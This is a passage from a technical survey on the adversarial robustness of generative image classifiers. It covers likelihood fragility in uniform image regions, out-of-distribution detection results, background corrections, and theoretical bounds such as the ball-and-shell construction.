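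$$\frac{dL}{dx_i}=\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial x_i}+\sum_j\sum_{y\in\{a,b\}}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial\mu_{j,y}}\frac{d\mu_{j,y}}{dx_i}+\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial s_{j,y}}\frac{ds_{j,y}}{dx_i}\right)$$

The first term is the one worked out above. The others describe how the change spreads through the network, and they can be much larger. In a variational autoencoder, a changed pixel can alter the latent code, and therefore the prediction for every pixel. In an autoregressive model, the changed pixel becomes part of the context for predicting later ones. In PixelCNN++, a pixel's predicted green value also depends linearly on its actual red value.

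An attacker who can push the two predictions apart or shrink the scale $s$ raises the cap $|\Delta|/s$, which weakens the guarantee from bounded likelihoods. Changing the pixel likelihood does not prevent this.

ABS is an exception, because it has a fixed scale and uses no encoder when it classifies. It searches afresh for the best code under each class, for every image. After a perturbation the old code is still available, so the score of the true class cannot fall further than the fixed-prediction formula allows. For a perturbation of L2 length $\epsilon$, Schott and colleagues bound the loss by

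$$\frac{\epsilon\,\|r_y\|}{s^2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{2s^2}$$

A wrong class's code can change to fit the altered image, but its best reconstruction can get closer by at most $\epsilon$, so its gain is also limited. This argument assumes that the search finds the best code, and no similar argument holds for a model whose network also outputs the scale.

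## Why do uniform image regions make the likelihood fragile?

In a patch of clear sky, each pixel has nearly the same value as its neighbours, so a model can predict it to within a brightness level or two. Maximum-likelihood training therefore makes the scale of the predicted distribution very small for these pixels. This gives them a high density, but a tiny deviation from the prediction then lowers the likelihood a lot.

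### How training shrinks the scale

If a network outputs a separate scale for every pixel, the best Gaussian scale is the root-mean-square error of each region. Where that error is $r$, training pushes $s$ towards $r$, and the average log-density per pixel value becomes

$$-\log r-\tfrac12\log(2\pi e)$$

Moving a pixel by a further $\delta$ then costs $\delta^2/2r^2$ nats on average.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the typical error is 0.1 in a patch of grass and 0.005 in the sky, the density of a sky pixel is 20 times as high, which adds 3 nats to the log-likelihood. But the same deviation lowers the log-likelihood 400 times as much in the sky as in the grass. Ordinary training does not penalize this sensitivity, because large deviations hardly ever occur in the clean skies of the training set.

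The argument applies to PixelCNN++ and to variational autoencoders whose decoders output a scale for each pixel. It doesn't apply to a Gaussian with a fixed scale, or with one learned scale for the whole image, because an error in the sky then counts as much as an error of the same size in the grass.

Normalizing flows have no scale parameter, but they can get the same effect by stretching the input. Where a flow stretches it by a factor of $k$, the determinant term adds $\log k$ to the log-density, and a pixel change of $\delta$ becomes a change of $k\delta$ in $z$. So $k$ plays the role of $1/s$. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out that this is odd, because the training objective rewards large derivatives while much earlier work penalizes them to make networks less sensitive to noise.

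Much of a good likelihood score comes from this kind of local predictability. Salimans and colleagues restricted PixelCNN++ so that each prediction used only a small window, 11 pixels wide and 5 high, plus five pixels to the left. The best restricted version still scored 3.07 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.92 for the full model, although the images it generated had no global structure.

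### Whole numbers and unlimited densities

Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, and on ordinary image files it has no upper limit. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, attribute this to pixel values being stored as whole numbers while many models treat them as continuous. Such a model can place a narrow spike on each of the 256 possible values. A Gaussian spike with weight $w$ and width $s$ has a density of $w/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$ at its centre, so each halving of $s$ improves the log-likelihood by one bit per dimension. This works on test images too, since they also contain only whole numbers. *Emerging Convolutions for Generative Normalizing Flows* (2019) warns of the same trivial solution for flows.

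In a perfectly uniform region, the model needs only a single spike, which it produces by copying the neighbouring value and letting the scale go to zero.

The usual remedy is dequantization, which adds uniform random noise $u$ between 0 and 1 to every pixel value, measured in brightness levels. Theis and colleagues prove that this makes the score meaningful again. If $q$ is the model's density and $Q(x)$ is the total probability it assigns to the unit-sized cell above the whole-number image $x$, then Jensen's inequality gives

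$$\mathbb{E}_u[\log q(x+u)]\;\le\;\log\int_{[0,1)^d}q(x+u)\,du\;=\;\log Q(x)\;\le\;0$$

A spike narrower than one level no longer helps, because the noisy values are spread evenly over the whole level and most of them miss the spike. The average log-density on noisy data is then a lower bound on a true log-probability. Conversely, van den Oord and colleagues treat a discrete distribution as an equivalent density that is constant within each level, so its score is directly comparable with that of a continuous model on noisy data.

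The noise also sets a minimum scale. Uniform noise one level wide has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.29 levels, and a Gaussian that fits the noisy data can't be narrower than that. But at that scale, moving a pixel one level from the mean lowers the log-likelihood by 6 nats, and moving it 8 levels lowers it by 384. Dequantization therefore prevents infinite densities, but the likelihood remains very sensitive to small changes.

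Binned probabilities, as in the discretized logistic mixture, solve the problem without noise, since no bin's probability can exceed 1. They don't set a minimum scale, but they remove nearly all the benefit of shrinking it further. With a scale of 0.1 levels, a single logistic centred on the correct value already gives it 98.7% of the probability. Halving the scale raises that to 99.99%, which adds only 0.013 nats to the log-likelihood, while the penalty for a one-level deviation doubles from 5 nats to 10.

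The scale of the logistic depends on how often real pixels deviate from the prediction. Suppose one pixel in a thousand is off by one level and the rest are exactly right. The best-fitting logistic then has a scale of about 0.066 levels, and a one-level deviation in a given direction has a negative log-likelihood of 7.6 nats, which matches its actual frequency of one in 2,000 pixels. The same logistic gives 114 nats for a deviation of 8 levels, but that figure is an extrapolation, because the data contain no such deviation. A mixture can avoid this problem by adding a second component. With a weight of one in a thousand and a scale of 10 levels, that component reduces the 114 nats to about 11. Training will produce it only if uniform surroundings are sometimes followed by an abrupt change, such as the edge of an object.

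### Grey, black and white

A discretized logistic treats pure black and pure white differently from other pixel values because its end bins include the tails of the distribution. In a mid-grey region, the model can give the correct value a probability of 99.6% only by shrinking the scale to about 0.08 levels. In a black region, it can reach the same probability with a scale of one whole level by placing the centre at −5, because the bin at 0 includes all the probability below it.

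Both solutions fit clean images equally well, and in both a deviation of one level lowers the log-likelihood by about 6 nats. A deviation of eight levels lowers it by 93 nats in the grey region but only 13 in the black one. Uniform black or white therefore need not be as fragile as uniform grey, at least with this pixel likelihood. Training doesn't guarantee the less fragile solution, though, because a very small scale centred on 0 also fits a black background almost perfectly. A Gaussian with learned scales has no end bins, so black is as fragile as grey under it.

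### A worked example

Suppose a uniform region has 500 pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Classes $a$ and $b$ predict values that differ by 0.002, about half a brightness level, which is too small to see. The pixels start exactly at class $a$'s prediction, and the attacker moves them all toward class $b$'s. The predictions and scales stay fixed. The table gives the class log-ratio from these 500 pixels in nats, and the drop in each pixel's own log-likelihood under class $a$.

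| Pixel likelihood | Clean | Moved by 1/255 | Moved by 8/255 | Drop per pixel at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, scale 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian, scale 0.005 | 40 | −117 | −1,215 | 19.7 |
| Logistic, scale 0.005 | 20 | −57 | −199 | 4.9 |

The full budget of 8/255 moves the log-ratio by about 3 nats with the larger Gaussian scale and by about 1,250 nats, or 400 times as much, with the smaller one. The log-ratio changes sign in both cases, but the label also depends on the evidence from the rest of the image. If the animal in the foreground provides 50 nats of evidence for class $a$, that evidence outweighs a shift of 3 nats but not one of 1,250, so with the smaller scale the featureless background decides the label.

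Under a logistic with equal scales, each pixel contributes between −0.4 and +0.4 nats, so the total stays between −200 and +200, and no perturbation can move it by more than 400. Here it moves by 219, because the clean pixels start close to the middle of that range. This is much less than 1,250, but still more than enough to outweigh 50 nats from the foreground.

A likelihood detector would probably flag the large shift, however. With a Gaussian scale of 0.005, each pixel's log-likelihood drops by about 20 nats, for a total of almost 10,000 nats under class $a$ and about 8,600 under class $b$. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is a rise of at least 4 bits per dimension. The threshold that Uesato and colleagues set was only about 3,500 nats below the average.

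But the attacker doesn't need the full budget, because moving every pixel by a single level takes the log-ratio from 40 to −117. If the rest of the image favours neither class, the altered image's log-likelihood under $b$ is only 37 nats lower than the original's under $a$, so a detector with a threshold thousands of nats away would miss the change.

Assuming fixed predictions is reasonable for a variational autoencoder whose code barely changes, but not for an autoregressive model such as PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from its neighbours. If an attacker shifts a whole region by the same amount, the region stays uniform, so the model still predicts its pixels well except at the edge. If the attacker adds irregular noise instead, the surroundings no longer look uniform, and the network may predict a larger scale. The table's figures could therefore be far too high for these models.

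### Uniform images get the highest likelihoods

Several groups have measured how strongly uniform areas affect the likelihood, though they were trying to recognize unfamiliar images rather than resist attacks. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and scored other images in bits per dimension, where lower scores mean higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.464. Photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset averaged 2.389, even though the model had never trained on them. A plain grey square scored 0.589, a log-likelihood about 6,100 nats higher than that of a typical test photograph. Random pixels scored 15.773.

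A Glow model of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, showed the same pattern. Test pictures scored 2.958, handwritten digits 1.833 and an all-black image 0.339. PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, and to the digits than to clothes.

Besides a small scale, low variation around the average brightness could also explain a high likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues separated the two terms of the flow's log-density, they found that the determinant term was responsible for the high likelihood of house numbers, as the stretching argument predicts. But house numbers still had the higher likelihood when they trained a version of Glow in which the determinant is the same for every image. They argue that this happens because the two datasets have similar average brightness but house numbers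 vary less around it, so they lie closer to the peak of the model's density. The researchers could also raise the likelihood of either dataset by moving its pixels closer to mid-grey. The predicted ordering holds for any latent distribution whose log-density is concave, so replacing the Gaussian over $z$ with a Laplace or logistic distribution wouldn't reverse it.

Closeness to the average can't fully explain high likelihood either. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tested 12 datasets on Glow and PixelCNN++ models trained on CIFAR-10. The dataset with the highest average likelihood consisted of images in a single random colour, many of them far from mid-grey. Three greyscale datasets with large black backgrounds came next, and uniform random noise came last.

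In their most controlled experiment, they averaged random noise over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and finally 32 pixels, which made the whole image a single colour. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew. They also compared the likelihoods with each image's file size after lossless compression, in formats such as PNG. The correlation was between −0.90 and −0.96 for the CIFAR-10 models, depending on the model and the compression format, and weaker for the Fashion-MNIST models, between −0.75 and −0.78. So most of the variation in likelihood across these datasets reflects how simple an image is, which compressed file size also roughly measures.

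In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Ren, Liu and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST and found that the share of completely black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its log-likelihood. When they mapped the log-likelihood of every pixel for a sample of clothes and digits, background pixels dominated the total in both. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models* (2019) similarly reports that the most probable images under a different kind of model, trained on CIFAR-10, had dull backgrounds and little contrast.

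### Small changes are expensive

The best evidence that small deviations greatly lower the likelihood comes from adding noise, since high likelihoods for uniform images don't show this by themselves. Song and colleagues scored the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with their PixelCNN, and 175 of them exceeded 4.5 bits per dimension. After they added a random integer between −8 and 8 to every pixel value, 9,874 did. The same noise reduced their discriminative network's accuracy only from 92.0% to 87.3%.

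To show that nothing in the dataset guarantees such tolerance, they described a classifier that uses the network's label below 4.5 bits per dimension and picks a random label above it. They calculated that it would be about 90.6% accurate on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones.

This PixelCNN had a 256-way categorical output, so it had no scale parameter that could shrink. The sensitivity must come from the probabilities, which can be as concentrated across 256 values as in a narrow bell curve. Changing the formula for the pixel likelihood therefore doesn't necessarily remove the sensitivity.

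Most of the increase was also unavoidable. Noise that takes 17 equally likely values has an entropy of $\log_2 17\approx4.09$ bits per pixel value. Apart from a small correction for clipping at black and white, even a model trained on the noisy images could not average below 4.09 bits on them, so a low likelihood is correct for these images.

Li and Kluger (2022) ran a subtler test in *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. They shifted all the pixel values, or a random half of them, up or down by one level, which is almost impossible to see. The likelihood fell sharply under all the standard models they tested. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the best model of the time led PixelCNN++ by 0.12 bits per dimension, or about 255 nats per image. On the altered images, the lead shrank to 0.02 bits per dimension. They conclude that much of the recent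 progress in likelihood came from modelling the last binary digit of each pixel value, which has almost nothing to do with what the image shows.

As a remedy, they train one model on images with many different amounts of added noise and give the network each image's noise level as an input. The resulting model was less sensitive to one-level changes, even when the noise level input was set to zero. They didn't report where in the image the sensitivity was greatest, so their result is consistent with the uniform-region explanation but doesn't confirm it.

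### Correcting for the background

If simple backgrounds inflate the likelihood, an obvious fix is to estimate that effect and subtract it. Ren and colleagues train a second model, with the same architecture, on images in which they have replaced a random share of the pixels, typically 10% to 20%. The damage destroys the shapes but leaves the general character of the background. The corrected score is

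$$\log p_{\theta}(x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

where $\theta$ is the ordinary model and $\theta_0$ the background model. If both describe the background equally well, it cancels, and only the object remains. In their maps of the corrected score, the pixels that mattered were indeed those of the clothes.

Serrà and colleagues make a similar correction without a second network by subtracting the image's compressed size from the model's score, both in bits per dimension. A simple image to which the model assigns high likelihood is then suspicious if a general-purpose compressor also compresses it to a small size. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) treats both methods as the same statistical test, which compares the model with a stand-in for the distribution of unfamiliar images.

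Both groups report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and a value near 0 means the detector almost always scores the familiar image as more suspicious.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Method | Likelihood alone | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST and digits | Ren and colleagues | 0.091 | 0.996 |
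| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | Ren and colleagues | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | Serrà and colleagues, Glow | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 and single colours | Serrà and colleagues, Glow | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Serrà and colleagues, PixelCNN++ | 0.526 | 0.535 |

The improvement is large when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the familiar ones, but it nearly disappears for CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects. It also depends on the compressor. For house numbers, the Glow result falls from 0.950 to 0.787 with PNG. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the method of Ren and colleagues requires someone to work out what the background statistics are and train a model of them. Ren and colleagues also tuned their method with a set of unfamiliar images, though not the ones they tested on.

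These corrections cannot change the label a generative classifier assigns, because they subtract the same number from the log-likelihood of every class and so leave the class log-ratio unchanged. At best they improve the detector, and even that is uncertain under attack. A perturbation that roughens a smooth sky also makes the file harder to compress, so subtracting the compressed size hides part of the evidence of the attack.

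### Do uniform regions cause wrong labels?

The same cancellation limits what we can learn about misclassification from the likelihood measurements. A black background can add a lot to an image's log-likelihood, but it affects the label only if the class models assign it different likelihoods. In the worked example, a difference of half a brightness level between the models was enough to do this, but that number was an assumption.

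Small disagreements of this kind are plausible, because different classes may have slightly different skies in the training set and separately trained models will never agree exactly. But Ren et al. mapped the likelihood of each pixel under one model, not the difference between two classes. Nalisnick et al. and Serrà et al. also studied models without classes.

Fetaya and colleagues instead attribute the fragility to variation unrelated to the class, such as the position and pose of a cat, which accounts for most of the likelihood on natural images. To test this, they replaced the black background of handwritten digits with greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10. The classifier still labelled 98% of the digits correctly, but it now gave high likelihoods to blends of two different images, as their CIFAR-10 model did. In this experiment, removing the uniform background made the model behave worse.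 Uniform areas can't be sufficient for failure, since digits on plain black have more of them than almost any photograph.

The two explanations are compatible, because a uniform sky is one kind of content that has little to do with the class, but they imply that the damage occurs in different places. If small scales cause the fragility, most of the change in the class log-ratio under attack should come from the smoothest parts of the image. Fetaya and colleagues attacked their classifiers but did not measure this, so the link from uniform regions to wrong labels is derived only from the formulas. It would be easy to measure in an autoregressive classifier, because the class log-ratio is a sum over pixels. One could map each pixel's contribution before and after an attack and compare smooth areas with textured ones.

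## Does an accurate density model guarantee robustness?

The weaknesses described so far come from flaws in the class models, such as scales that are too small or predictions that differ slightly for no good reason. Fetaya and colleagues proved that improving the density model does not guarantee robustness. They constructed a data distribution and a nearly perfect model of it, and showed that an attacker can still turn almost half of all inputs into confident errors that cannot be detected with any likelihood threshold.

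### A ball and two shells

The data are points in $d$ dimensions, in two equally common classes. Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius $1+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is also the attacker's L2 budget. Nearly all of class 1 lies in a thick shell between radius 2 and radius 3. A tiny share of each class lies in the ball of radius 1. If $U(a,b)$ is the uniform distribution between radii $a$ and $b$, then

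$$p(x\mid 0)=\lambda_1U(0,1)+(1-\lambda_1)U(1,1+\Delta)$$
$$p(x\mid 1)=\lambda_2U(0,1)+(1-\lambda_2)U(2,3)$$

Since $\lambda_2$ is much smaller than $\lambda_1$, a point in the ball almost certainly belongs to class 0. A classifier using the true distribution would output 0 up to radius $1+\Delta$ and 1 from radius 2 onwards, and no small change to a point could make it misclassify that point.

The model $q$ describes class 1 perfectly but simplifies class 0 by spreading the probability evenly over the ball and the thin shell together, so $q(x\mid 0)=U(0,1+\Delta)$.

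In high dimensions, the ball makes up almost none of that volume. Volume grows with the $d$-th power of the radius, so the ball's share is $(1+\Delta)^{-d}$. With $d=3{,}072$, as in CIFAR-10, and $\Delta=0.05$, the share is $1.05^{-3072}$, or about $10^{-65}$. The model assigns this probability to the ball under class 0, where the true value is $\lambda_1$.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how costly the error is. $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is the average number of nats of log-likelihood lost by using $q$ instead of $p$ on data from $p$. Only the class 0 points in the ball cost much, and they are rare, so

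$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\le\lambda_1\,d\log(1+\Delta)$$

Any $\lambda_1$ below about 0.00007 keeps this bound under 0.01 nats. At $\lambda_1=0.00006$, it is 0.009 nats, or about 0.000004 bits per dimension. A test set of 10,000 points would contain an average of 0.3 points from the ball, so the error would probably go unnoticed. The divergence in the other direction is even smaller, at most $\log\frac{1}{1-\lambda_1}\approx0.00006$, because the model almost never generates a point in the ball.

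However, the model misclassifies points inside the ball. Let $\lambda_2=6\times10^{-10}$, so that the true probability that a point there belongs to class 0 is 99.999%. The model's class log-ratio is $\log\lambda_2+d\log(1+\Delta)\approx-21+150=129$ nats in favour of class 1.

The attacker takes a class 0 point from the thin shell, which the model labels correctly, and moves it inwards by at most 0.05. It is now in the ball, where the model is almost certain of the wrong label. The thin shell contains almost half of all the data. (The formal theorem promises more than a third.)

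A detector that rejects low-likelihood inputs doesn't help, since $q(x)$ is 129 nats higher in the ball than in the thin shell. The stricter rule of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, which checks the likelihood under the predicted label, also fails, because class 1 has a much higher density in the ball than in its usual shell. A detector that also rejected suspiciously high likelihoods could catch this attack. But if a separate ball of radius 1.007 replaces the thick shell, class 1 has the same density everywhere it occurs, and that detector fails too.

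If a model is accurate, the places where it assigns high density to a confident mistake must have a small total volume. The example still works because an attacker only has to start within $\Delta$ of such a place, and in high dimensions the region within $\Delta$ of a small set can be very large.

### What the construction proves

For any limit on the two divergences, any confidence and any budget, an example like this exists in high enough dimension. So no general theorem can guarantee that a small KL divergence makes a classifier robust or its errors detectable.

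This doesn't show that real image models fail in this way, because the data are artificial and the model's one error is placed within reach of almost half the data. With the same budget, a divergence limit of 0.01 and 99.999% confidence, the construction needs only about 640 dimensions, fewer than the 784 of an MNIST image. Some generative classifiers did resist attack on MNIST, so high dimension alone can't explain why some classifiers resist attack and others don't.

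Real models are also much less accurate than the theorem assumes. In Li and Kluger's comparison, the best model of the time led PixelCNN++ by about 255 nats per image, which implies that PixelCNN++ was at least that far from the true distribution. The theorem matters mainly for future models, because it shows that even an enormous improvement in likelihood would not by itself guarantee robustness.

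Section 2 of the paper states that maximum likelihood minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, the divergence from model to data. Section 3 gives the correct direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, because both divergences are small in the example.

### Why maximum likelihood neglects the label

In the ball-and-shell example, the misleading region is almost invisible to the training objective. Fetaya and colleagues argue that the class label itself has a similar problem on real images. The loss for an image and its label splits into two parts:

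$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}[-\log q(x)]+\mathbb{E}[-\log q(y\mid x)]$$

If a model assigns equal probability to all $C$ classes for every image, the second term is $\log C$. Predicting every label correctly and with certainty would reduce it to zero, so the most the model can gain is $\log C$, or 2.3 nats for ten classes. The first term is about 6,430 nats for the PixelCNN of Uesato and colleagues. Modelling the rounding of pixel values improved PixelCNN++ by about 400 nats per image, more than 170 times the gain from perfect label prediction.

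Results with larger label sets are similar. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) trained a model on ImageNet photographs with 1,000 classes, where the label carries only about 0.003 bits per dimension. Conditioning on the label had little effect on the likelihood but greatly improved the look of the generated images.

Theis and colleagues use the same arithmetic to show that a model with a good log-likelihood can still generate poor samples. Suppose a model samples from an excellent image model 1% of the time and generates pure noise the other 99%. Its log-likelihood is at most $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats below that of the excellent model.

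Learning the labels improves the likelihood only slightly, but a model with unlimited capacity and data would still learn them correctly. A real model has limited capacity, and it can usually lower its loss more by predicting textures better. The objective does penalise confident errors severely, since $-\log q(y\mid x)$ has no upper limit, but this favours hedging between the classes, which doesn't help the model classify. When Fetaya and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ classifier on likelihood alone, it labelled only 25% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

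### Why a wrong label doesn't look like an outlier

One might still expect a classifier that separates the classes to assign an image a very low likelihood under the wrong label, such as a cat picture labeled "dog". How low depends on the margin that a confident prediction needs.

If the correct class leads each of its $C-1$ rivals by at least $m$ nats, and the classes are equally common, its probability is at least

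$$\frac{1}{1+(C-1)e^{-m}}$$

With ten classes, the lead of 13.8 nats given earlier makes this at least 99.999%.

If a model with equal class priors puts the odds that a picture shows a cat rather than a dog at a million to one, the picture's log-likelihood is only about 13.8 nats lower under "dog" than under "cat". The log-likelihoods of ordinary photographs differ by thousands of nats. The threshold of Uesato and colleagues is about 3,500 nats below the average. The wrong label alone would push a typical image past it only if the classifier put the odds against "dog" at about $10^{1520}$ to 1, which no classifier with a realistic error rate could justify.

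This weakens the best argument for generative classifiers, which was that an altered cat picture can have a normal likelihood as a dog only if it really resembles one. At these margins, the unaltered cat picture already has a normal likelihood as a dog, so the attacker only has to reverse the small difference between the classes.

### Even a perfect model can be fragile

In the ball-and-shell example, the true distribution allows a robust classifier, but the learned model does not produce one. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, removed model error by studying classifiers that use the true distribution of each class. They proved that such a classifier can still be vulnerable to arbitrarily small perturbations if the classes have very different variances. Suppose one Gaussian class has almost no variance in some direction, while the other varies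 in every direction. As the small variance approaches zero, almost every point of the first class gets arbitrarily close to the decision boundary.

The problem of unequal scales can arise even when the density model is accurate. Suppose the model correctly predicts the same value for a pixel in a smooth region under both classes, but with a scale of half a brightness level under class $a$ and 5 levels under class $b$. Suppose the rest of the image provides 100 nats of evidence for $a$. Changing that pixel's value by 7.2 levels is then enough to cancel all the evidence, and it lowers the image's log-likelihood by only about 100 nats.

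Richardson and Weiss also prove a version for discrete values. If a feature takes one value with probability approaching 1 in the first class, and the second class gives every combination of values some probability, then almost every image of the first class is one level from the decision boundary. A corner pixel that is always black in the first class and only usually black in the second would be an example.

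If the two classes are instead spherical Gaussians with equal variance and means that are far apart, then in any number of dimensions, almost no point can change label under a perturbation smaller than half the distance between the means.

To test this on realistic images, they fitted mixtures of Gaussians to photographs of faces and generated new datasets from the mixtures, so that the optimal classifier was known exactly. In the asymmetric version of the male–female task, an average L2 change of 0.9 fooled the optimal classifier, and the altered faces looked almost identical to the originals. In the symmetric version it took 3.3, which visibly changed the face. But convolutional networks trained on the symmetric datasets were still fragile. In the smile-recognition task, an average change of 0.86 fooled the network, while fooling the optimal classifier took 3.14. Fragility can therefore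 come from the data or the learning method, and a perfect density model would remove only the second cause.

A perfect density model doesn't guarantee that the likelihood detector works either. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that a density depends on the coordinates used for the input. Stretching the space around a point lowers its density without changing the object it describes. Under weak assumptions, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density the same everywhere, so that a threshold can't single out any point. The class log-ratio doesn't have this problem, because the stretching factor cancels, as the determinants do in a flow. The objection applies to continuous inputs. Under a discrete model, relabeling the image files doesn't change their probabilities, although it isn't obvious that improbable files are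 the ones a user would want to reject.

### Limits that apply to every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived a limit that holds whatever the classifier is, generative or not. They assume that a generator $g$ produces each image from a list $z$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. They also assume that $g$ is smooth. In the simplest case, moving $z$ by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$. If no class covers more than half of the images, the distance $r(x)$ from an image to the nearest generated image with a different predicted label satisfies

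$$P\big(r(x)\le\eta\big)\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/2L^2}$$

At $\eta=2L$ the right-hand side is 0.83, so a change of size $2L$ can alter the predicted label of at least 83% of images.

The proof relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that if a region contains half the probability, the points within distance 2 of it contain at least 97.7%. Any division of the $z$ space into classes therefore leaves most points close to a boundary. Because the map from $z$ to images is smooth, most images are also close to a boundary. This limit on robustness is least severe when the boundaries in the $z$ space are flat.

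Whether $2L$ is small depends on the dimension. If we rescale images to have the same average length as their $z$, a typical image has length about $\sqrt d$. With $L=1$, a change of $2L$ is 20% of the image's length for $d=100$ and 2% for $d=10{,}000$.

Fetaya and colleagues give an example of one flawed model, on data that a better classifier could handle robustly. Fawzi and colleagues limit the robustness of every classifier, including a perfect one, but only for data from a smooth generator. The ball-and-shell data violate that assumption because a gap of almost one unit outside the ball separates the classes, and a generator that produces both has to jump across it. In the Fawzi bound, the altered image may also truly belong to the new class, whereas the true class stays the same in the ball-and-shell example.

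For CIFAR-10, with a generator that uses 100 numbers, the bound implies that a change of at most 10% of the image's length can alter the label of a quarter of images. The equivalent figure for the networks Fawzi and colleagues attacked was 0.02% with standard training and 0.2% with adversarial training. The bound therefore allows classifiers to be much more robust than those networks, and it does not explain why they were so fragile. Fawzi and colleagues also argue that if human vision is robust to small changes, smooth generators with very many inputs can't be good models of natural images. A generator with a separate function for each class needn't be smooth in their sense.

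They also offer some encouragement for generative methods. Any classifier can be modified to first replace each input with the nearest image the generator can produce. The smallest change of any kind that fools the modified classifier is at least half as large as the smallest on-manifold change that fools the original.

A related theorem by Shafahi and colleagues assumes that each class has a density of at most $U$, which limits how concentrated the class can be. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the classifier assigns a class less than half of the space, an image of that class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-U\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$. For real images, $U$ is extremely large. A score of 3.02 bits per dimension corresponds to an average log-density of about 10,600 nats. With $\log U$ at that value,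 the bound is not positive until $\epsilon$ reaches 58, which exceeds the largest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images, 55.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that concentration of this kind is necessary: a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a very small volume. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues shrank high-resolution photographs to a range of sizes. The classes became more concentrated as the resolution rose, which should make robustness easier, but adversarial examples became easier to find. They leave open whether the data or the networks are responsible, but their result makes it hard to attribute the vulnerability to geometry alone.

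### When a good model does help

Recent theory makes the gap between accuracy and robustness precise. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, compare a classifier's error rate under attack with the best possible error rate without attack. Let $\mathcal{E}_r$ be the difference when the attacker can move inputs by up to $r$, and let $B_r$ be the probability that an input has a point with a different predicted label within distance $r$. They prove that

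$$\tfrac12(\mathcal{E}_0+B_r)\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_r\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_0+B_r$$

for every classifier and every distribution. A better density model can reduce $\mathcal{E}_0$, the ordinary excess error, without doing anything about $B_r$. In the ball-and-shell example $\mathcal{E}_0$ is about 0.00003 and $B_r$ is about 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues also show that some of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable even when the distribution is fully known. For example, the label that is less common overall may be slightly more probable within a narrow strip of inputs. A classifier that ignores the strip loses a little accuracy, while one that respects it creates a boundary that nearby inputs can be pushed across. In some regimes, a classifier that achieves the best possible rate of ordinary error cannot also achieve the best rate under attack.

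Robustness to errors in the model is different from robustness to attacks on the input. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) measures the former for individual predictions, as the smallest change to the learned distribution that would alter the label. This is useful for seeing how much a prediction depends on exact probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction will withstand an attack on the image.

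The most positive result comes from Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. They run images through a pretrained encoder, fit one Gaussian per class to the outputs, and classify with Bayes' rule. For an exact Gaussian mixture, they can compute a distance within which the label provably doesn't change. If the true distribution $P$ of the encoder's outputs has a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ from the fitted mixture $Q$, then

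$$\mathrm{CertAcc}(P)\ge\mathrm{CertAcc}(Q)-\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

where the certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee at the chosen distance.

The ball-and-shell example, where the divergence is tiny and the classifier still fails, is consistent with this. A small divergence can only carry over robustness that the classifier already has on the model's own samples, and in that example it has little: nearly all the class 0 points that the model generates also lie in the thin shell, within reach of the ball. This suggests a simple test for any generative classifier, which is to generate samples from each class model and attack them. If the attacks succeed, a better fit to the data won't be enough to make the classifier robust.

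Passing that test would not yet guarantee anything for a pixel model. The penalty $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ reaches 100% at a divergence of 2 nats, and PixelCNN++ was at least 255 nats from the distribution of real images.

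## Why did these classifiers do well on handwritten digits?

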